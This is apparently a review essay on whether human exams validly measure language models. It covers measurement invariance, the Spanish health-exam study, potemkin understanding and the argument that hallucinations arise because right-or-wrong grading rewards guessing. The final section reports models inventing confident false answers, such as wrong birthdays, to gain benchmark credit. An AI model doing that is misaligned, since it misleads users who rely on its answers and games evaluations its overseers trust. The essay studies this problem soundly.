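Most of the researchers who altered GSM8K and MMLU questions did not test people on the new versions. Spain's exams for specialist training in the health professions allow a closer comparison of models with people, because there are figures for how often candidates chose each answer. Researchers can use these figures to check whether models and people get the same questions wrong, which a total score can't show.

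### Equal totals with different meanings

Suppose two classes take a mathematics test with ten plain sums and ten word problems. The first class reads the test's language fluently and averages 7 out of 10 on each half. The second is better at mathematics but still learning the language. Its pupils all get 10 on the sums and average 4 on the word problems. Both classes average 14 out of 20, but totals in the second class differ only because of the word problems, so a higher total there may mostly reflect better reading.

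This test lacks measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, give the standard definition, which amounts to

P(answers | ability, group) = P(answers | ability).

People of equal ability should be equally likely to answer a question correctly, whichever group they belong to. The example violates this condition because a pupil from the second class is less likely to solve a word problem than a pupil from the first who is equally good at mathematics. The condition still allows one group to be better than the other.

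Real data from a chemistry test in Israel show something similar. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, by Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, compared 931 high school students with six chatbots that each took the test 20 times. The table shows five of the 22 questions.

| Question | Students correct | Chatbots correct |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 48% | 98% |
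| 20 | 55% | 100% |
| 6 | 92% | 48% |
| 15 | 78% | 37% |
| 22 | 66% | 24% |
| Average of all 22 | 71% | 76% |

The students and the chatbots have similar average scores, but the correlation between their results on the 22 questions is about −0.07. Knowing which questions the students found hard would be almost no help in guessing which ones the chatbots missed. The correlation is imprecise because it is based on so few questions.

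Zeinfeld and colleagues also compared students and chatbots who had done equally well on the rest of the test. One of their methods found ten questions on which the two groups still differed, with the chatbots doing better on four and the students on six. Some of the difference may reflect how well the chatbots read the page rather than how well they know chemistry, since they received the test as a PDF with figures and formulas. Three of the six chatbots were also older models, such as GPT-4o.

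### Four exams and twelve model configurations

*Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions Specialty-Access Examinations* (García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues, *JMIR Medical Education*, October 2026) made a much larger comparison, using the January 2026 exams in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. Spain ranks candidates for specialist training by their score on one of these exams and their academic record. Each question has four options, and candidates gain three points for a right answer and lose one for a wrong answer.

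The researchers gave the four exams' 839 valid questions to GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and to Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5. Each of the six answered once with a neutral prompt and once with a prompt that framed the model as an expert, for a total of 12 configurations. The best, GPT-5.2 at high effort with the neutral prompt, got 94.8% right, including all but one of the 203 medical questions. The weakest, Claude Haiku 4.5, got 85.2%.

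García-Hidalgo and colleagues could compare people and models on 828 questions. For each question, they calculated the share of candidates who got it right, excluding those who left it blank, and the share of the 12 configurations that got it right. They then compared the two rankings of questions using a rank correlation, which is 1 if people and models found the questions hard in exactly the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

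| Exam | People correct | Models correct | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 67.7% | 95.9% | 0.30 |
| Nursing | 61.7% | 92.9% | 0.38 |
| Psychology | 55.2% | 89.8% | 0.49 |
| Pharmacy | 65.6% | 94.6% | 0.38 |
| All four | 62.5% | 93.2% | 0.40 |

People and models therefore agreed to some extent. The models averaged 72% on the tenth of the questions that people found hardest and 100% on the easiest tenth. But the correlation of 0.40 is hard to interpret by itself, because all 12 configurations answered the same 668 of the 828 questions correctly. Those questions tie for easiest, so the models' results can't be used to rank them by difficulty. Ties could also explain why the correlation is lowest in medicine, where the models made the fewest mistakes, and highest in psychology, where they made the most.

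### Why the comparison needs a simulation

Even if people and models found questions hard in the same order, the ties would keep the correlation well below 1. To see why, suppose that models' odds of a right answer are 20 times people's on every question, and that the 12 configurations answer independently.

| People correct | Odds for people | Odds for models | Each model correct | All 12 correct |
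|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 80 to 1 | 99% | 86% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 20 to 1 | 95% | 56% |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | 5 to 1 | 83% | 11% |

The first two questions differ greatly in difficulty for people, but the models will often get a perfect result on both. The correlation of 0.40 should therefore be compared with the correlation expected if models were just much stronger candidates.

García-Hidalgo and colleagues estimated that figure with a simulation based on item response theory, which Paquin and Jain also applied to MMLU. They set each question's difficulty from the candidates' results and gave the simulated models one uniform advantage. They chose its size to match the real models' average score, not the correlation they were trying to explain. Over 2,000 runs the expected correlation was 0.63, with a range of 0.59 to 0.66, and no run produced one as low as 0.40.

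The simulation also predicted about 51 questions that fewer than half of the candidates got right but every configuration answered correctly, and there were actually 147. There were no questions that at least 80% of people but fewer than half of the configurations got right. The simulation predicts this asymmetry too, because models this strong rarely fail on anything easy.

So the models do not behave like candidates who are uniformly better at everything on the exam. This result held when García-Hidalgo and colleagues assumed that every question separates strong and weak test-takers more sharply, and when they allowed for lucky guesses. But a single scale could still fit the results if some questions separate test-takers more sharply than others, and the researchers accept that they have not excluded every explanation of this kind.

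The 12 configurations are also only four models in different settings, and versions of the same model tend to succeed and fail together. In the extreme case of 12 identical copies, all 12 would answer the hardest question in the table above correctly 83% of the time instead of 11%. This dependence could explain part of the excess of questions that were hard for people but that every configuration answered correctly. It would also make the models' ranking of questions noisier, which would lower the correlation.

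A smaller mismatch was that candidates had the images that come with some questions, such as scans, while the models received them only in the medical exam. In nursing and pharmacy, the models' accuracy was 71% on image questions and 95% on the others. This affects only 24 of the 828 questions, too few to account for much of the gap.

If the difference is real, the study does not explain it. Candidates may struggle with facts that they seldom meet but that appear often in a model's training data. McCoy and colleagues' account implies that a question's difficulty for a model depends partly on how common the relevant text is, but nobody has measured that for these questions. Models are less likely to have memorised answers to newly written exams, but earlier exams and textbooks cover the same material, and García-Hidalgo and colleagues did not test for contamination.

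### Which wrong answers the models chose

If models share people's misconceptions, they should choose the same wrong options. The 12 configurations gave 672 wrong answers, and 63.7% of these were the wrong option that candidates chose most often. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%.

Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so that is weaker evidence of shared mistakes than it sounds. Suppose half the candidates answer a question correctly and the rest split 30%, 15% and 5% over the wrong options. Among candidates who got it wrong, 60% chose the most popular wrong option. García-Hidalgo and colleagues used this share as their baseline, and it was 64.9% for the questions the models missed. The models were 1.25 percentage points below it, well within the margin of error.

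The researchers conclude that the data show neither shared misconceptions nor a difference from people beyond the plausibility of the options. They seem a little too cautious about shared misconceptions. The baseline comes from people's own choices, so by this measure a model that got a question wrong picked the popular wrong option about as often as a person who got it wrong. This counts somewhat against the idea that models fail differently from people, at least on this sort of question. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers devised the baseline after seeing the data, and their margin of error treats repeated mistakes on one question as independent.

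The models were also much better than people at avoiding tempting wrong answers. On 147 questions, the most popular answer among candidates was wrong. (The earlier group also had 147 questions by coincidence, and only 77 are in both.) Candidates got 24% of these 147 right and the models 80%. The models scored 96% on the remaining questions, so what misleads people also misleads models, but to a lesser degree.

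García-Hidalgo and colleagues warn against reading a model's score as if it were a candidate's. They do not claim to have shown a failure of measurement invariance, because a formal test would need each candidate's answers to the whole exam and they had only totals for each question. They also don't conclude that the exams are bad for choosing doctors and nurses, or that the models would do well or badly with patients.

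### Other comparisons of difficulty

An earlier study reached a similar result with different subjects. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, tested 18 models on multiple-choice questions in reading, US history and economics to see whether models could stand in for the pupils who try out new test questions. The models' answers correlated better with people's in reading than in the other subjects, but the correlations were not very strong overall. Säuberli and colleagues advise against using models for such trials without further preparation.

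They also compared how answers were spread across the options, which is more informative than counting right and wrong answers when a model makes few mistakes. If 60% of pupils choose A and 30% choose B, a model that behaved like the group would give A a probability of about 60% and B about 30%. The larger models were far too confident. Temperature scaling, which flattens a model's probabilities without changing their order, brought them closer to the spread of people's answers. This suggests that some of the disagreement comes from how confident the models are, not from how they rank the options.

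Models can rank questions roughly as people do and still misjudge how hard they are. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites a study in which ten models consistently underestimated the difficulty of 1,031 questions from a national test in Brazil. Telling a model to act like a weaker student doesn't necessarily help. In another study the paper cites, o1 got 99.0% right whichever kind of student it was told to play. These results are equally consistent with models being much better than people on the same scale and with models having separate abilities, which is why the simulated figure matters so much in the Spanish study.

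### The case against human tests

Sühr and colleagues first argued in 2025 that researchers should stop using human tests as evidence that models have human traits, and should develop tests for AI instead. They compare the practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse, and a reading of 0 would not mean it is dead.

Sühr and colleagues base their argument on how psychologists build a test. Psychologists define a trait, write questions that should reflect it, and try these on a sample of the people the test is for. They then check statistically whether the answers vary together as the theory predicts, and revise the test if they do not. The meaning of a score depends on this work, which applies only to the population sampled. Sühr and colleagues point out that nobody would use the SAT, written for older teenagers, to assess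 young children. With a model, the questions may relate to the trait differently, or the trait itself, which psychologists defined by observing people, may not exist in any comparable form.

A common way to check the first of these is to write the answer to question i as

X_i = α_i + λ_i × ξ + ε_i,

where ξ is the trait, λ_i is how strongly the question reflects it, α_i is a baseline and ε_i is noise. If α_i or λ_i clearly differs between people and models, equal scores don't mean equal amounts of the trait.

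Much of the evidence comes from personality questionnaires. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, gave two questionnaires to people and three models and compared which answers varied together. The patterns differed, which suggests that the traits may not exist in the models at all. Average scores can hide this difference. Suppose a questionnaire asks for ratings of "I am talkative" and "I am quiet" from 1 to 5. A model that answers 4 to both scores 4 on the first and 2 on the second, which is scored in reverse. Its average of 3 is about the same as a typical person's, although its answers contradict each other. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites a study of three models in which this tendency to agree accounted for up to 1.5 points on the scale.

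This may not carry over to exams. A questionnaire has no right answers, so a habit of agreeing can produce an ordinary profile. On a four-option exam, a model that always gave the same letter would score about 25%, and no such habit could produce 95%. Answers to tests with right answers also seem to have more structure. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) analysed the answers of 5,055 models to 858 benchmark questions and found three interpretable dimensions. The first was strongest in GSM8K's mathematics problems, the second in questions about everyday procedures and the third in questions about common misconceptions. Because each was strongest in a different benchmark, the dimensions may partly reflect the benchmarks' formats. The analysis also included no people, so it cannot show that human answers have the same dimensions.

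The Israeli chemistry test suggests that right answers do not guarantee invariance either. ETS, which runs the Graduate Record Examination, uses critical thinking as an example in *how do we evaluate large language models*. A critical thinking test for people may allow for differences in reading ability, but it probably assumes that everyone can count and knows north from south. Models read very well but may lack those basic skills. The same wrong answer could then reflect poor critical thinking in a person and poor counting in a model.

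A more general reply to Sühr and colleagues is that a test can be useful without measuring a human trait. A hospital choosing a model to answer questions about drug interactions needs to know which one will be right most often. If models with higher pharmacy exam scores also answer those questions better, the exam helps the hospital choose, whether or not any of the models knows pharmacy the way a pharmacist does. Likewise, if a heart rate monitor on a robot arm reliably showed a higher number before the motor failed, a mechanic would have good reason to use it.

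Much of Sühr and colleagues' argument still holds after this reply. Someone has to check the prediction on models, because evidence that the exam works for pharmacists doesn't show that it works for models. Sühr and colleagues ask for much the same thing when they call for new validation, and they accept that comparing models with people can be informative. The disagreement is over claims that put a person and a model on one scale, such as the claim that GPT-4 scored at the 90th percentile of the bar exam. Comparing the scores requires only a fair choice of test-takers, but concluding that GPT-4 had more legal ability than most of them requires measurement invariance, which OpenAI did not test.

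## Defining a concept correctly and then failing to use it

An exam covers only a small part of its subject, and examiners assume that someone who answers its questions correctly understands the rest. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) formally explains why this assumption is reasonable for people and when it would be wrong for language models.

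Mancoridis and colleagues open with an example about rhyme. GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when it had to supply the last word of a poem's third line, to rhyme with "out" in the first, it chose "soft". When asked, it also recognised that the two words don't rhyme. The researchers think no person would give this combination of answers. They call such failures potemkins, after Potemkin villages, which were facades made to look like real settlements.

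### Why a few questions are enough for people

The framework treats a concept as a rule that separates valid texts from invalid ones. Let X be all the texts that bear on the concept, such as poems and definitions. An interpretation is a function f that labels each text in X as valid (1) or invalid (0). One interpretation, f\*, is correct. F_h is the set of interpretations that people can have, so every member of F_h except f\* is a human misunderstanding.

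In theory there are countless ways to misunderstand a concept, but Mancoridis and colleagues argue that people fall into only a few of them. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. An examiner can therefore choose questions that rule out all the usual mistakes. A keystone is a set of questions S, with none to spare, for which

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

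Suppose people make only two mistakes about the ABAB scheme. Some think neighbouring lines have to rhyme, and others think only the second and fourth lines do. The table shows which poems each kind of reader would accept as ABAB.

| Reader | Poem 1 (ABAB) | Poem 2 (AABB) | Poem 3 (ABCB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understands the scheme | yes | no | no |
| Thinks neighbouring lines rhyme | no | yes | no |
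| Thinks only lines 2 and 4 rhyme | yes | no | yes |
| Hypothetical model | yes | yes | no |

A right answer on poem 1 rules out only the first mistake, and a right answer on poem 3 rules out only the second. Together the two poems are a keystone, because only a person who understands the scheme gets both right. The model in the last row gets both right too, but it wrongly accepts poem 2. Poems 2 and 3 are also a keystone, and the model would have failed that pair. An examiner's choice between the two pairs can therefore change whether a model passes, though it makes no difference for people.

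Mancoridis and colleagues write F_l for the set of interpretations that models can have. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers every question in a keystone correctly but its interpretation f differs from the correct one, f\*. They conclude that keystones are valid tests for models if F_l = F_h, though it would be enough for F_l to contain nothing outside F_h. If F_l does contain interpretations outside F_h, a model that scores 95% on one sample of exam questions should still score about 95% on another sample of the same kind, but we can't infer from its score that it can use the concept elsewhere.

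The logic is sound but harder to apply. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the framework gives no way to prove that a given set of questions is a keystone. The framework also does not allow for slips. A person who knows the haiku rule and once miscounts a syllable has, strictly, an f that differs from f\*, though nobody would call this a misunderstanding.

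### The dataset and the failure rates

Mancoridis and colleagues reasoned that a person who can clearly define a haiku knows what one is, so they tested models first on definitions. They chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models defined each concept, and the researchers judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. The models then had to use the concepts in three ways.

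In the classification task, the models labelled each example as fitting the concept or not. The examples of literary techniques and game theory came from the researchers, poetry competitions and economics PhD students, and half of them fitted the concept. For the biases, the models labelled Reddit posts by whether the writer showed a given bias, and the majority view of three psychologists counted as the right answer.

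In the generation task, the models wrote an example of the concept that met extra conditions, such as being about friendship, using dialogue and including the word "gravity". In the editing task, they changed an example so that it fitted the concept or stopped fitting it, for instance by filling in the missing part of a haiku.

The "potemkin rate" is the share of wrong answers on concepts that the model had defined correctly. Because guessing gets half of the yes-or-no classifications right, Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the rate for that task, so a rate of 1 means the model did no better than guessing. The table lists plain error rates for all three tasks, along with the doubled rate for classification.

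| Model | Classification, doubled rate | Classification errors | Generation errors | Editing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.57 | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 0.66 | 33% | 62% | 52% |
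| Overall | 0.55 | 27% | 40% | 40% |

The LessWrong post suggests that the doubling was meant to make the numbers bigger, and halves all three columns to undo it. But only the classification rates were doubled. Gemini 2.0 Flash has a rate of 1.00 for generating game theory examples because it got all nine wrong, and halving that rate would wrongly imply 4.5 failures.

The overall rates hide large differences between the domains. These are the error rates averaged over the seven models:

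| Domain | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The models were best at recognising game theory concepts and worst at producing examples of them. The extra conditions probably explain much of this. One task asks for a game with a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium in which player 1 takes the first action with a set probability, say 0.3. In such an equilibrium, the players choose at random with fixed probabilities, and neither can gain by changing theirs. Player 2's two actions must therefore pay the same on average:

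0.3a + 0.7c = 0.3b + 0.7d

Player 2 gets a or c from one action and b or d from the other. Payoffs of a = 8, b = 1, c = 2 and d = 5 work, since each action then has an expected payoff of 3.8. Player 1's probabilities therefore depend on player 2's payoffs, which is easy to get backwards. A student could define the equilibrium perfectly and still fail to construct this game on the first attempt.

The results for psychological biases were the reverse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote examples that the psychologists accepted every time, but it disagreed with them on 31% of the Reddit posts. A model probably needs a fair grasp of the biases to write good examples on request, so the posts themselves may be debatable. In one, a 19-year-old is troubled by his girlfriend's secrecy about her phone, and the question is whether his reaction shows naive cynicism, the habit of assuming that other people have selfish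 motives.

Other failures are harder to excuse. In an example from Mancoridis and colleagues, GPT-4o states that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third. But for a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, it gives an impossible length for the third side, which must be more than 5 and less than 9.

A definition is also an easier test than most exams, which usually require students to apply what they have learned. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore simulated larger keystones, each with a definition and up to four correct classifications. They counted a concept as understood if the model then got ten more classifications right. The share counted as understood rose from 19% with the definition alone to 40% with four classifications added. That more than doubles the share, though they call the gain modest, and it suggests that an exam with application questions would have exposed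 many of these failures.

The figures also suggest that the models handled some concepts well and others badly, as pupils might. A model with a 73% chance of classifying any example correctly, whatever the concept, would get ten in a row right only 4% of the time, and four earlier successes would not improve its chances.

### Models that judge their own answers

A model might fail because it has a wrong but stable idea of a concept, like the person who counts 5-8-5 syllables in a haiku, or because its answers contradict each other. To separate the two, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate query, each model judged whether its own text was an example. The person who counts 5-8-5 would pass this test because they would accept their own bad haikus.

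GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in about 30%. The reasoning models did so much less often, o1-mini in 8% of cases and o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 in 2% or less. (The published figures are twice these, again so that 1 means guessing.) Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that incoherence causes the potemkins. That is plausible for GPT-4o, but DeepSeek-R1 almost never contradicted itself and still got 24% of the classifications wrong, so most of its errors must have another source, such as harder examples or debatable labels.

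The second procedure needs no human graders and works for any subject:

1. The model answers a conceptual question from MMLU. If it is right, the test continues.
2. The model writes five new questions about the same concept.
3. It answers each question, and also writes a version of the answer with a subtle error.
4. In separate queries, it grades both versions. It should accept the first and reject the second.

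The test includes spoiled answers because a model that accepts every answer would otherwise look perfectly consistent. In one example, Claude asks how two people are related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answers that they are third cousins, then marks that answer wrong.

Mancoridis and colleagues describe the resulting rate as a lower bound, because the test misses cases where a model gives a wrong answer and then accepts it. When a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade was wrong, and both count as misunderstanding. The models' grades differed from the expected ones in 31% of cases, and doubling that gives the measured rate of 0.62.

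This bound counts mistakes of every kind, including ordinary ones. A person or model that answers 81% of questions correctly and grades 81% of answers correctly, with the two kinds of error independent, would reject 2 × 0.81 × 0.19 = 31% of its own answers. The grading instructions also required completely correct reasoning, so the model might reject a right answer over a loose explanation. The first step is a weak keystone even for people, because they can guess the answer to a four-option question.

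### People who can define but not apply

Mancoridis and colleagues did not give their tasks to people. To address the worry that people might fail too, they show examples of model mistakes that, in their view, nobody who understood the concept would make. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* replies that students memorise definitions all the time without being able to apply them, though its author expects that people would fail less often than the models did. Such guesses about people can be wrong. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026) re-examines a claim that models trail people in language comprehension and argues that the claim overestimated how well people do.

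Research on mathematics teaching gives some idea of how well people use definitions they have learned. In *Interactions between defining, explaining and classifying*, Alcock and Simpson tested 132 first-year students at a high-ranking British university, four weeks after the students had learned the definitions of increasing and decreasing sequences. The students sorted 15 sequences into increasing, decreasing, both or neither. The sequence 1, 3, 2, 4, 3, 5, for example, is neither, although it drifts upwards.

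The students got 78% right on average. Those who had just read the formal definition scored 79%, while those who had first explained the idea of an increasing or decreasing sequence in their own words scored 89%. The quality of a student's definition correlated at only 0.34 with their score. These percentages are not directly comparable with the models' 73%, because the concepts were different, the students had four options instead of two, and some had given poor definitions.

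An earlier study by the same researchers is more directly relevant to the framework. They gave students the definitions to consult while sorting the sequences. Alcock and Simpson report that some students' answers still fitted no single rule. If so, human misunderstandings are not always few and regular, and people can be incoherent in much the way that Mancoridis and colleagues describe in models.

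Asghari (2026), in *Surprises from mathematics education research*, reviews a study by Edwards and Ward of eight students in a group theory course. The students had to decide whether given objects satisfied definitions that were written in front of them. When given a new definition for multiplying sets, some instead used a rule for multiplying brackets that they remembered from school algebra. Researchers in this field distinguish a person's concept definition, the words they would use to define the concept, from their concept image, the examples and associations that come to mind. People often use the image to judge whether something fits a concept, even when they know the definition.

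So people can define a concept correctly and still misapply it, at least when the concept is hard, as in abstract algebra. They may not do this with simple concepts. Few people who could explain an ABAB rhyme scheme would offer "soft" as a rhyme for "out". How much more often models fail this way than people do is unknown, and finding out would only require giving people the same tasks.

### Reasoning models and later studies

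DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 are useful to compare because DeepSeek trained both from the same base model, but only R1 is a reasoning model. R1 made fewer classification errors (24% against 29%), about as many generation errors, and more editing errors (52% against 36%). In the automatic test, all three reasoning models had higher rates than GPT-4o. But each model wrote its own questions, and the reasoning models may have written harder ones or graded more strictly, so the test is a poor way to rank models.

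A search in December 2026 found no repeat of the study on that year's models. The closest follow-ups concern related gaps. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) tests whether models that know what a character in a story believes can use that knowledge to predict or judge what the character does. It reports that on one benchmark a Llama model identified the mental state 99.4% of the time but answered only 27.5% of the applied questions correctly. On a second benchmark the gap was at most 8.5 points, and on a third a Qwen model did better at a more applied task. Changing how the models were run recovered part of the loss, so the models already had some of the missing ability.

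Reasoning seems to help with this kind of consistency. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), reasoning models' lead over most other models was widest on a benchmark that gives credit only when a model answers every question of a type correctly.

*ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) tested reasoning models on puzzles about simple concepts such as "above and below", with ten test cases for each rule. Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one case for 93% of the rules but all ten for only 23%. Its overall accuracy was 63%, so if its errors had fallen at random, it would have solved all ten for about 1% of the rules. Here too, the model evidently applied some rules reliably and others poorly.

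### Is next-token prediction the cause?

Next-token prediction would explain the gap. Web text repeats the definition of a haiku many times in nearly the same words, but it may contain no haiku that meets a new set of conditions. On McCoy and colleagues' account, the definition should therefore be easier to produce. But Mancoridis and colleagues did not vary how models were trained, so their results can't show that next-token prediction causes the gap. Students who have read a definition more often than they have used it show a similar gap.

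These failures have competing explanations. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) attributes them to the architecture of language models, arguing that models learn to explain a procedure through one pathway and to carry it out through another. In one of its examples, a model correctly explains how to compare decimals but cannot compare them reliably. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book, treats potemkins as evidence that models have real but uneven understanding, tied to the statistics of their training data. It also repeats the claim, which the original study did not test, that no person who could give the definition would fail in these ways.

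The dataset would allow a small test of the training-text explanation. It includes familiar concepts, such as the haiku, and obscure ones, such as accismus, the pretended refusal of something one wants. If the frequency of examples in web text matters, models that define both correctly should make more mistakes in using accismus than in using the haiku.

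## Guessing instead of admitting ignorance: what right-or-wrong grading hides

Most exams count the right answers and treat wrong answers and blanks alike. Two candidates can both score 60% even though one left the remaining questions blank and the other made up answers to them. When a language model makes up something plausible but false, researchers call it a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

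Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argue that models hallucinate because pretraining leads them to make some errors even if the training text contains none, and right-or-wrong grading then rewards guessing. A revised version of their paper, with new experiments, appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

### Why pretraining leads to errors

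The argument about pretraining is that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Kalai and colleagues imagine a quiz in which half the statements come from the training text, which they assume to be free of errors, and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can take this quiz. It accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods, and rejects it otherwise. They prove that

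error rate ≥ 2 × (share of the quiz misjudged) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is false, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the cut-off and the share of the training text that does.

When the statements are answers to questions, the theorem uses the numbers of valid and false answers to each question. A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". Suppose a model gives the true date too little probability in 30% of its training examples. It then rejects those dates in the quiz, but it accepts no false dates.

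- **Quiz:** The rejected examples are 15% of the quiz, because training text makes up only half of it.
- **The model's own output:** If δ is small, about 30% of what the model writes also lies below the cut-off. Very little of that can be valid, since each question has only two valid answers and each of these has a probability of at most 1/364. Nearly all of it is therefore false.
- **The bound:** With δ = 0.01, the error rate is at least 2 × 0.15 − 2/364 − 0.01, or about 28%.

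δ is a weak measure of calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days that had a forecast of 70%. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model that gives too much probability to everything above the cut-off could predict its training text better by scaling those probabilities down.

Spelling and grammar follow patterns, so a model can learn to recognise mistakes in them, but birthdays follow no pattern. To estimate how many birthdays a model won't have seen, Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, about a fifth of future sightings will probably be of new species. Likewise, if a fifth of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, about a fifth of the birthdays in further text of the same kind would be new to the model. Text of this kind states the dates, so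 a model that imitates it will make up dates for people whose birthdays it hasn't seen.

The share of facts seen once, s, therefore sets a floor on errors. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The headline figure of 20% needs a great deal of data. For a perfectly calibrated model and s = 20%, the floor is about 19% with a billion examples but only about 8% with a million.

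This floor applies to models fresh from pretraining. A program that answers everything with "I don't know" makes no errors but predicts its training text very badly. Later training can move a model toward admitting ignorance, and Kalai and colleagues reject the view that hallucinations are inevitable.

The theory supports only part of McCoy and colleagues' explanation. Like theirs, it attributes errors to the attempt to match a body of text, and it fits GPT-4's poor recall of obscure people's birthdays. But the proof doesn't require a model to predict one word at a time, so the same minimum error rate would apply to any method that matched the text equally well.

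### When a guess is worth making

Kalai and colleagues accept that later training reduces hallucinations, and they attribute those that remain to how benchmarks score answers. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer or a blank earns 0, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, which is more than a blank earns whenever p is above 0. A blind guess among four options earns an average of 0.25 points.

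If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses L points, a guess with probability p of being right is worth p − (1 − p) × L on average, which is positive only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). An examiner who wants answers only when confidence is above t should set the penalty at t/(1 − t). For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the 2025 version misprints it as 2), and a blind guess with a 25% chance of being right is worth 0.25 − 0.75 × 3 = −2.

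| Confidence required | Cost of a wrong answer | Value of a blind guess among four | Value of an answer with an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +0.25 | +0.80 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.50 | +0.60 |
| 75% | 3 | −2.00 | +0.20 |
| 90% | 9 | −6.50 | −1.00 |

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues checked ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards. Nine, including Humanity's Last Exam and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), graded answers as either right or wrong. The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades responses to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" might score only 3 or 4 because it is unhelpful, while a fair answer with factual errors scores 5 or 6. The sample is small, but developers often report results on these benchmarks.

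Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, clearly show the effect on rankings. Kalai and colleagues gave the questions to two OpenAI models, first unchanged and then with an instruction to make their best guess because only correct answers earn credit.

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, ordinary prompt | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, ordinary prompt | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
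| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

With the ordinary prompt, o4-mini scored higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, though it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models were told to guess, GPT-5-mini scored higher. Its extra answers covered about 62% of the questions but added only about 6 points of accuracy, so roughly 9% of them were right, compared with 43% of the answers it had chosen to give under the ordinary prompt. It had been declining mostly questions it would have got wrong, and the accuracy score gave it no credit for that.

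GPT-4's exam scores hid a similar difference. Reinforcement learning from human feedback left the scores about the same, but OpenAI's charts, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the probabilities GPT-4 gave the four answer letters matched how often it was right much less closely after that training. Anyone using those probabilities to decide which answers to check would have been better off with the earlier version.

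### Students guess too

Students guess on multiple-choice questions and bluff in essays for the same reason. The idea that grading rewards this isn't new, as The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out. Some examiners have long acted on it by penalising wrong answers. India's JEE, NEET and GATE entrance exams do this or have done so, as have the AMC mathematics competitions and older versions of the SAT and the Graduate Record Examination.

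Such penalties are often mild. The Spanish health exams give 3 points for a right answer and subtract 1 for a wrong one, so a blind guess among four options earns 0.25 × 3 − 0.75 × 1 = 0 points on average. A candidate who can rule out just one option gains on average by guessing, even with little confidence in the answer.

Right-or-wrong exams therefore hide guessing in people as well as in models. Kalai and colleagues think that people learn at work and among friends that bluffing has bad consequences, whereas developers judge models mostly by exams. A patient can also reasonably expect a doctor who guessed on a licensing exam to look up a dose before prescribing it. A model's exam score doesn't justify the same trust, because the model may guess when answering a patient just as it did on the exam.

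### AA-Omniscience

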